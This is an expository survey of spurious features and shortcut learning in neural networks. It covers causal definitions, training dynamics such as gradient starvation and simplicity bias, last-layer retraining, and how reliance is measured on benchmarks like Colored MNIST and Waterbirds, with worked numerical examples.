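# Spurious features in learned representations, and whether training for necessary and sufficient causes reduces reliance on them

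## Spurious features, causal features and learned representations

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine it. Neural networks often predict from such features, and their predictions go wrong when the correlation no longer holds. In a common example, a network learns to recognise dogs from photographs in which most of the dogs stand on grass and most of the other subjects do not. Grass alone predicts the label fairly well in these photographs, and the network comes to depend on it. It then does well on similar photographs but badly on a photograph of a dog in a tiled kitchen.

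Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, use this example to define the basic terms. A photograph is a list of pixel values, X. The label Y is 1 if an annotator sees a dog in the photograph and 0 otherwise. The network computes a much shorter vector Z = f(X), the representation, and predicts Y from Z. A single entry of Z may mix fur with background lighting, so it need not match anything people have a word for. "The grass feature" therefore means a function of the pixels that equals 1 when there is grass and 0 otherwise, even if no single entry of Z tracks it.

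The ordinary way to train such a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the predictor h with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the label. The formula does not distinguish dogs from lawns. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained this way exploits every correlation in the pooled training data, on the assumption that later data will come from the same distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data for which that assumption fails because features and labels are related differently than in the training data.

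Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. In 44% of the papers, a correlation was called spurious because it does not generalise, and in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task. The causal definition is the relevant one for a method that aims to find causes. Under it, changing a causal feature would change the label, while a spurious feature is correlated with the label but changing it would have no such effect. A spurious feature can therefore still be a reliable predictor. For example, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other. Bell and Wang note that this relationship is spurious even though it is probably stable and quite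 useful. A model that relies on a spurious feature risks errors when the data distribution shifts, but not every shift will reveal that reliance.

### Intervention and counterfactual

Correlation cannot define "whose change would change the label". Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs show a dog, and that there is grass in 450 of the dog photographs and 50 of the others. Of the 500 photographs with grass, 450 show a dog, so P(dog | grass) = 0.9. If we painted grass into all 1,000 photographs and changed nothing else, half of them would still show a dog. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(dog | do(grass)) = 0.5, where the do-operator marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. Painting the grass out of every photograph would also leave the probability of a dog at 0.5, so grass has no effect on the label. Painting a dog's face into every photograph would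 raise that probability to 1.

A counterfactual concerns a single case whose outcome is already known. For example, if a photograph of an empty lawn is labelled "no dog", we can ask what its label would have been with a dog's face in the picture. Wang and Jordan write Y(Z = z) for the label a photograph would have had if its feature had taken the value z. They use these counterfactual labels to define the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that the label would appear with the feature and disappear without it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about interventions require more than observational data, and even experiments are not enough on their own to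 determine what would have happened to the same individual.

Causal claims of this sort rest on a diagram of what influences what. In Wang and Jordan's diagram, an unobserved cause C, which they describe as the design of the image, has an arrow to every pixel, and every pixel has an arrow to the label. C has no direct arrow to the label because the annotator sees only the image. Grass and dog face are both functions of the pixels, and they are correlated because C influences all the pixels together. Intervening on grass means holding C fixed and changing the pixels until the grass is there.

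"Change the pixels" is ambiguous, since one can remove a dog's face by erasing the dog or by turning its head away. Wang and Jordan therefore average over the pixel changes that produce the desired value, weighting each by how likely it is given C. They acknowledge that the result then depends on the population of images. If most photographs without a dog's face show dogs looking the other way, annotators will still label them "dog", so the face is not necessary for the label.

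### Encoded, used and causal

Whether a representation encodes grass, whether the prediction uses grass, and whether grass makes something a dog photograph are separate questions, and each needs its own test. To test encoding, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover grass from Z. To test use, they change the grass, hold the dog fixed and measure how much the network's output changes, which is the network's reliance on grass. To test causation, they would make the same change to the photograph and ask the annotator to label it again. A network relies on a spurious feature when changing that feature changes the output but not the true label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines zero reliance formally. If X(z) is the input as it would have been with the irrelevant property set to z, the prediction from X(z)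 must equal the prediction from X(z′) for every pair of values z and z′.

Water in the background doesn't make a bird a waterbird, but recent models still pick up a good deal of information from backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 image models on pictures with the object removed, and all of them named the missing object more often than chance. This shows that models can get information about the object from the background, but not that they use it when the object is visible. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested this more directly, with 23,176 composite images that keep the bird, its position and its size fixed while the background changes. Moving a bird from its usual type of background to the other type lowered the accuracy of vision-language models in all 12 comparisons. Other differences between the scenes and traces of the compositing make it somewhat less certain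 that the type of background caused the drop.

A network can also predict badly even when it encodes the causal feature well. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which 95% of the training backgrounds match the bird. The network's accuracy was 73.8% on its worst combination of bird and background, but 93.7% when plain grey replaced the background. When the training data contained no mismatched examples, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks had encoded the information about the bird, but the background outweighed it. These networks were pretrained on a large image collection, which might explain some of the result, but the researchers found a similar gap without pretraining. They joined an easy image (a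 handwritten 0 or 1) to a harder one, and the easy half always matched the label in training. The networks scored 0% on their worst combination of the two halves. A logistic regression on their internal features could still identify the harder half with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

It is unclear how far this generalises. Last-layer retraining keeps the representation and refits only the final classifier. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) states that the method's success depends on ERM having learned both kinds of feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls such conditions "highly nontrivial" and notes that they lack a theoretical justification.

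A probe can also mislead in the opposite direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. They then copied the internal state of single patches from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's state did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying a patch's state could change the answer from 1 to 2. A probe's score on grass is therefore weak evidence of whether a classifier relies on grass.

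### Where spurious correlations come from

Many spurious correlations arise because the label and the spurious feature have a common cause. An owner who walks a dog in the park and photographs it there puts both the dog and the grass into the picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, explains the waterbird case similarly. A bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so habitat and label are correlated although neither causes the other. The correlation lasts only while the common cause affects both. If someone photographs ducks in a barn, the birds' traits no longer determine the habitat in the picture, but the ducks are still waterbirds.

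In other cases the label produces the spurious feature. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged cancerous. They may have known things that the image does not show, which would make the ink more informative than the lesion's appearance. But the ink is useless in deployment, where the network has to help make the diagnosis before anyone has marked the lesion.

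*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that can be solved by hand. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The label is Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance σ², and the label then produces X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1. With σ² = 10, predicting Y from X₁ alone leaves a mean squared error of 10, while predicting it from X₂ alone leaves an error of about 0.95, because X₂ is a nearly clean copy of the label. Least squares with both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1), about 0.09, and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), about 0.91. ERM therefore minimizes training error by putting almost all the weight on the spurious feature. If X₂ is then set to a million, the prediction is near 909,000 whatever the value of Y. The rule "predict X₁" has a larger training error, but it is the only one of the three whose error stays bounded however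 X₂ is changed.

Selection can also create a correlation when the way people collect data favours certain pairings, such as cows photographed in pastures and camels in deserts.

The direction of the arrows in a causal diagram affects which training penalty is suitable. Veitch and colleagues show that if the label causes the input, a prediction that ignores an irrelevant property must be statistically independent of that property among examples with the same label. If the input causes the label and a common cause links the label to the property, the prediction must be independent of the property across all examples. A predictor generally cannot meet both conditions, so a penalty that enforces the right condition for one structure may do harm in the other. Wang and Jordan's diagram has arrows from pixels to label but none from label to pixels, and it does not cover surgical ink.

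### Why low error cannot separate them

Researchers usually test a trained network on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, so a network can pass by relying on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. A network could pass a held-out test with the same arrangement by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. This network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

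In that example, the rules are equally accurate. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance, and they found that changing the random seed alone can change which one it returns. They argue that in many perception tasks, too, the relevant features contain enough information to recover the label. A predictor that relies on those features can then be as accurate as any other, but the training objective does not favor it.

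The other possibility is worse: the spurious feature may lower the error. Go back to the 1,000 photographs and suppose that the dog's face is visible in 350 of the 500 dog photographs, equally often with grass and without, while the remaining dogs look away. These rules then give:

| Rule for answering "dog" | Correct, original photographs | Correct, grass behind half of each class |
|---|---|---|
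| Face visible | 850 | 850 |
| Grass present | 900 | 500 |
| Face or grass | 935 | 675 |

ERM selects the last rule, which also scores best on any held-out set from the same source, so more data of the same kind would not change the choice. The strength of a feature's association with the label therefore does not show whether the feature is causal. Real datasets show similar patterns. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how much information different features carry about the label in a collection of acted emotional speech, and found surface features of the video about as informative as facial expression.

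Information from outside the pooled data might help distinguish causal features from spurious ones. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that researchers usually shuffle their examples before splitting them, which discards the record of where each example came from. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the difference hints that pasture is not what makes an animal a cow. Their method needs data divided into environments, such as countries. Wang and Jordan work from a single undivided dataset, which is harder, so they have to rely on assumptions about the causal diagram instead.

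According to Pearl's hierarchy, a system that optimises a property of the observed data, with no reference to the world beyond them, remains at the level of association however sophisticated its objective, even if that objective has a causal name. Any causal content in the objective must come from its assumptions or from how people gathered the data, and the assumptions may be false for the photographs being used. Anyone training for necessary and sufficient causes therefore has to establish whether an objective computed from the training data can favour the causal feature over a spurious one that predicts the label as well or better.

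## Why training favours shortcuts: theory and experiments on what is learned first

A network can rely on a spurious feature even when the causal feature would predict every training label on its own. The explanation must lie in how gradient descent reaches a low loss, since the loss alone does not explain this. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and changes each one in small steps, in proportion to how much the change lowers the loss. A feature that is easy to extract lowers the loss quickly, so the weights that carry it grow first. As they grow, the error on most examples shrinks. Because that error drives all further learning, the causal feature gets a weaker training signal than it would have had alone, and training may end before the network gives it much weight.

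*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains shortcuts using two properties of features. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A lawn that fills most of a photograph may be more available than a dog's face in one corner, even if the face is more predictive.

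### A worked example

Suppose a causal feature c always equals the label y, which is 1 or −1, and a spurious feature s, also 1 or −1, equals y in 90% of examples. The inputs are c and 3s, so the spurious input has three times the scale of the causal one. A linear model predicts w_s·3s + w_c·c, starts with both weights at zero, and minimises half the mean squared error with a learning rate of 0.1.

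Each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its input and the current error. At the start, the error is y. The average of s·y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the signal for w_s is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, while the signal for w_c is 1. After one step, the weights are 0.24 and 0.1. The spurious feature then contributes 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 to the output, and the causal feature only 0.1. The signal for w_c drops to 1 − 2.4 × 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.324 because the spurious feature has removed most of the error.

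| Steps | Spurious contribution (3w_s) | Causal contribution (w_c) | Signal for w_c | Output when y = 1 and s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.32 | −0.62 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.43 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The model gets every mismatched example wrong until step 16. If both features had the same scale, the starting signals would be 0.8 for the spurious feature and 1 for the causal one, and the causal feature would lead from the first step. Each feature's predictivity is the same in both versions, so the change in availability alone reverses the order. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for a simplified model. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are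 the strengths of the spurious and causal features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If strength is measured by variance, the left side is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 in this example and the right side is 1, so the condition holds.

This model eventually recovers because it is linear, the causal feature is perfect and training goes on long enough. With an imperfect causal feature, such as a dog's face that is sometimes turned away, even the lowest-loss solution would keep some weight on the grass. The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses two-layer linear networks, in which ordinary gradient descent from small weights learns the components of the data one by one, from largest to smallest, while an idealised version of a newer family of optimisers learns them all at the same speed.

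### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how extreme the effect can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A "linear" feature needs one piece, with positive examples on one side and negative on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. In one of their datasets, each of the 50 features predicted the label perfectly, and one was linear while the other 49 were 5-slab.

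Shuffling a feature's values across examples breaks its link with the label, which shows whether a trained network relied on it. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' ability to separate the classes to chance, while shuffling the other 49 features, the slabs, all at once barely changed even the networks' raw outputs. The networks had the capacity to learn the slabs, since networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using them. Similarly, when images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

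In another test, the simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy and each 7-slab feature with 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 94–95% on new data. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had apparently fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning the rule that explained them. A shortcut can therefore reduce accuracy even on data from the training distribution. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarially perturbed inputs removed the bias.

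Shah and colleagues only hypothesised that the spurious features in real data are simple. Their experiments also provide little evidence about how the simple feature comes to exclude the others. Work on gradient starvation addresses that question.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea to features of unequal strength and traced the effect to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. An example's margin, m, is the network's output multiplied by the label. The size of the example's training signal is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 when m = 0 but only 0.018 when m = 4. Once grass alone gives a margin of 4 on most dog photographs, those photographs contribute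 almost nothing to learning about the dogs themselves.

They illustrated this with two curved classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When a small shift left a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network separated them using only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not help. In their formal definition, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens between two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, assuming a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

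Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the outputs, which discourages large margins. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%. On Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit predicts its label in training but usually predicts the wrong label in testing, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But the second result is ambiguous evidence about starvation, because colour is the better predictor in training. It agrees with the label in 80% of one training environment and 90% of the other, while random errors in the labels limit digit shape to 75% accuracy. ERM would therefore rely on colour even without starvation. The researchers also tuned all methods on the test environment. The penalty did not remove colour from the network either.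 When colour was the only information in the image, the network still used it and scored 9.4%.

Later work has analysed networks without the assumption of near-linearity. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, each input is a list of d entries equal to 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is informative alone. The third entry is spurious and matches the label except in a share λ of examples, and the rest are noise. The proof follows a two-layer network through training:

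1. The weights on the third entry quickly align with the output layer, so that each step reinforces the last.
2. Both features then grow geometrically at similar rates, but the spurious one has a head start of order √d.
3. Large margins on the matched examples suppress further growth of the causal feature exponentially.

As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on matched examples and 0% on mismatched ones, even with enough data to learn the causal rule if the third entry were noise. The theorem requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero. In simulations with a fixed share, some neurons did learn the causal rule later, after about 500 steps when d was 100. In a simplified one-neuron version, how fast the causal feature grows depends strongly on the share of mismatched examples, λ. Once the spurious feature has levelled off, the causal one grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1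 − λ)/λ), which is 0.40 when 10% of examples are mismatched and 0.09 when 1% are.

Even then the network does not forget the spurious feature, and separate groups of neurons encode the spurious and causal features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already observed both in experiments, and found that simpler or stronger spurious features slow the learning of causal ones.

Changing the optimiser or the training procedure may weaken the effect, even when the spurious feature is unknown. On similar artificial data, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with the optimiser Adam used the causal feature more than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. However, Adam had not helped with the curved classes of Pezeshki and colleagues. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training in rounds, with each round blocking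 weight changes along the directions that dominated earlier rounds. In a case of extreme simplicity bias, this made the network learn the complex features.

### Predictivity against availability

The experiments above mostly vary how complicated a feature is. Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. They drew two numbers for each example, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, and multiplied each by its own scale before embedding both in a 100-dimensional input. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so the researchers measured how much more the network used it than that classifier did.

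When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut's scale was 64 times larger, they over-relied on it even though its predictivity was only 0.85. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. The pattern also held when a standard image network (ResNet-18) had to classify pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network was biased towards the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

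They then trained the same kind of network on bird photographs in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures whose background didn't match the bird fell by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on these pictures. The network's reliance on the background therefore depends on the background's size and colour as well as on how well it predicts the label.

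Hermann and colleagues also proved that very wide two-layer networks have an availability bias if they use ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), but not if they are linear. The proof approximates the ReLU network's behaviour with a simpler formula and makes the important assumption that examples of the same class vary very little.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions of a kernel

The neural tangent kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. It is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so the network learns separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, independently. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ. With squared loss, the error along that pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where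 η is the learning rate and t is time, so patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first. In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 9.66 for a pattern made mostly of the spurious feature and 0.34 for one made mostly of the causal feature.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to data that fall into clusters, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water. A strong spurious correlation makes the matched clusters large and the mismatched ones small. For linear networks they proved two results, which take a simple form if the cluster means are perpendicular. Let π be a cluster's share of the data, r the length of its mean, and V the average variance within clusters. Then:

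- the eigenvalue for the cluster's direction is V + πr²;
- the size of the weight on that direction after training with squared loss is πr/(V + πr²).

Suppose two matched clusters each hold 45% of the data, two mismatched clusters each hold 5%, r = 1 and V = 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15, so the network learns the matched directions almost four times as fast as the mismatched ones. The final weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the imbalance persists after training converges. If V is 0.001, the final weights are 0.998 and 0.98, and the imbalance nearly disappears. This helps explain why Hermann and colleagues, who assumed very small variance, found no bias in linear networks.

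Learning speed still does not reliably predict final influence. A longer mean always raises the eigenvalue, but it lowers the final weight once πr² exceeds V. Lim and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also proved that strong spectral decoupling brings a linear network to the same decision boundary as squared loss, which still favours the large clusters. Limiting the margins therefore does not always remove the shortcut.

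For nonlinear networks, there are only observations. Lim and colleagues measured availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the kernel's top eigenvectors, and compared the true labels with "shortcut labels". After 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy, alignment was higher for the shortcut labels by 0.098 ± 0.013 on Colored MNIST and 0.020 ± 0.016 on CelebA. The difference on Waterbirds was 0.015 ± 0.045, which is compatible with no difference, though it was clearer with squared loss. For the photographs, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at the networks' own test predictions. The match between these labels and the predictions is therefore unsurprising, but their alignment with the kernel is more informative.

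The shortcut's availability rose with spurious strength, which is how often the shortcut label agrees with the true label. It also rose when the researchers enlarged a patch that marked the class in images of digits. The linear theory predicts the first effect. In the four-cluster example, raising the matched share from 90% to 98% moves the eigenvalues from 0.55 and 0.15 to 0.59 and 0.11. A test that adjusts spurious strength therefore changes availability along with predictivity.

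Two further experiments show the measure's limits. On a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a network trained from scratch first learned to answer "landbird" every time, because most of the birds were landbirds. The background label was less available than the true label throughout, yet the final predictions were closer to the background label. In a task with cats and dogs, where colouring was the spurious feature, the shortcut was more available to a network trained from scratch, but the true label was more available to one pretrained on a large image collection that included both animals. So availability depends on the network's starting weights as well as on the data.

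### What retraining the last layer shows

A network that learns the spurious feature first can still learn the causal one. The Waterbirds experiments with grey backgrounds showed that a network can encode the bird well and still classify images by the background. Kirichenko and colleagues used this finding to develop deep feature reweighting. They train a network by ERM, discard its final layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set. This set has equal numbers of examples from every group, where a group is a combination of label and spurious feature.

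| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

For comparison, group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs group labels for all the training data, reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) evaluated representations in the same way on several image and text problems. ERM's features were highly competitive with those from specialised robustness training, while the architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

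These results can be reconciled with those of Shah and colleagues, who tested what the networks used rather than what they encoded, mostly with a perfect shortcut. When Kirichenko and colleagues used similar joined images, they could recover the harder half almost as well as a network trained on it alone, as long as 1% or 5% of the training examples broke the correlation. The failure with cars and trucks occurred only when the correlation was perfect. This fits the XOR analysis, in which exceptions to the correlation allow the causal feature to grow.

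The gains from last-layer retraining come mainly from the balanced data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained by ERM at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The information about which feature is causal therefore comes from the balanced data, where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, rather than from retraining itself.

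Retraining only the last layer is sometimes not enough to remove a network's reliance on spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues studied an image network that followed shape over texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data the method can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves models susceptible to spurious correlations. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that features from earlier layers are often far more useful on shifted data than the features fed to the last layer. Even without data from the new distribution, classifiers trained on earlier layers often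 rivalled last-layer retraining that used such data.

When a method that alters the representation raises worst-group accuracy, the representation may have improved, or the final classifier may only have put more weight on a causal feature that ERM had already encoded. Researchers can tell these apart by refitting the last layer of an ordinary ERM network on the same data, with the same balance between groups, and comparing the results. Even a better representation may not improve predictions, because a final classifier fitted to the original biased data can come to rely again on any usable trace of the spurious feature.

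Changing the representation can help most when ERM has not encoded the causal feature, because reweighting the last layer cannot recover a missing feature. ERM is most likely to miss the causal feature when it is complex and almost no training examples break the spurious correlation. Applying PNS only to the last layer can't help in that case, and a method that trains the whole network still needs some signal from which to learn the feature.

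## How reliance on a spurious feature is measured

Photographs from the web don't come with a record of which features determined their labels, so researchers usually measure reliance on data they build themselves. They let one feature determine the label and add a second, spurious feature that is only correlated with the label or its cause. They also set the strength of this correlation, called the spurious strength. They train a network on data where the correlation is strong, then test it on data where the correlation is weaker, absent or reversed. If accuracy drops even though the causal feature is as informative as before, the network probably relied on the spurious one.

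### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 500 dogs and 500 cats. Most of the dogs are on grass and most of the cats are on tiles, so that the background matches the animal in 95% of images. That gives 475 dogs on grass, 475 cats on tiles, 25 dogs on tiles and 25 cats on grass. One classifier uses only the background and answers "dog" whenever there is grass. Another uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time in each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

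worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct predictions in g ÷ images in g)

| Images with matching background | Background classifier: average | Background classifier: worst group | Object classifier: average | Object classifier: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The background classifier has the higher average accuracy at 95% and the lower at 75%. The classifiers are the same in both cases, but average accuracy also depends on the mix of images in the test set. The two classifiers rank in the same order by worst-group accuracy in every row.

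Worst-group accuracy is a noisier measure, because the groups that determine it are small. With 25 images in a group, the standard error of the object classifier's accuracy is 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a group of 250. Taking the minimum also tends to select a group that scored low by chance, so the reported figure tends to be too low. The measure also requires background labels. If the classifier also relies on collars, which more dogs than cats wear, groups based on background may not reveal it.

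A low score in one group can have other causes. For example, the cats on grass might be further from the camera. A classifier that never had access to the background would then also do badly on them, so its score is a useful comparison.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known dataset of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from grey images of handwritten digits. They built it in four steps:

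1. Give digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25 to get the final label y.
3. Copy y into a colour variable z, then flip z with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if z = 1 and green if z = 0.

The colour depends on the final label, including its errors, so the label causes the spurious feature, as it did with the surgical ink. Colour therefore carries information about the label errors that the digit's shape cannot.

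A classifier that uses only shape is right whenever step 2 left the label alone, which is 75% of the time in every environment. A classifier that uses only colour is right whenever step 3 left z alone, which is 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments (85% on average) and 10% in the test environment. In the pooled training data, the colour classifier is right and the shape classifier wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, while the reverse has probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Colour is therefore more likely to be right when the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier for the pooled training data always follows colour.

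Arjovsky and colleagues compared ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to learn a representation for which the same classifier is best in every environment. They also used ERM to train a network on grey images, so that it could not use colour.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
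| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% in training, so the ERM network must also have memorised some individual examples.

We can convert the test scores into a rough measure of reliance. Suppose a network recognises both features perfectly, gives the shared answer when they agree, and follows shape in a fraction q of the images where they disagree. Its test accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.65q. By this formula, the ERM network followed shape in 11% of the conflicts and the IRM network in 88%. But the formula gives only 97% for the network trained on grey images, which had no colour to follow. The remaining 3% must come from other errors, such as misread digits. A network that guesses at random scores 50%, which the formula converts to 62%. Low OOD accuracy can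 therefore come from reliance on the spurious feature, failure to use the causal one, or both.

Reversing the correlation between colour and label in the test images helps distinguish a model that relies on colour from one that is guessing. If colour matched the label in half of the images, both models would score 50%. If it matched in only 10%, the model that relies on colour would score near 10%, a result that is much harder to explain without colour.

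Another check is to swap the roles of the features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is the unstable one. A method that simply suppresses colour would do well on the original task and badly on the swapped versions. The expected failure of the practical form of IRM was more evident in the swapped versions.

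### Graphs, sound and paired inputs

The Spurious-Motif benchmark, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the design to graphs. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its construction. Each graph joins a motif (a cycle, house or crane) to a larger base (a tree, ladder or wheel), and the motif alone determines the label. Each motif has a matching base, which appears with probability b, and each of the other two bases appears with probability (1 − b)/2. Researchers train with b = 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and test with b = 1/3, where the base gives no information about the label. A classifier that uses only the base has an accuracy of b in training and 33% in the test, while one that uses only the motif has an accuracy of 100% in both.

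One standard method, GSAT with a GIN network, scored 52.7%, 49.1% and 44.2% on the test as b rose. The decline is consistent with growing reliance on the base, although the standard deviations over four runs were 3 to 6 points. Accuracy was far below 100% even at the lowest b. Guessing and predicting from the base alone both give 33%, so the scores do not show how much of the shortfall came from reliance on the base and how much from difficulty recognising the motif.

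The benchmark also records which edges belong to the motif, so researchers can check the importance scores that these methods assign to edges. They compute the probability that a random motif edge scores higher than a random base edge. At b = 0.9, Cai and colleagues raised this probability from 72% to 80% by feeding the importance scores back through the same network. Accuracy stayed at 44%, so better importance scores do not always mean better predictions.

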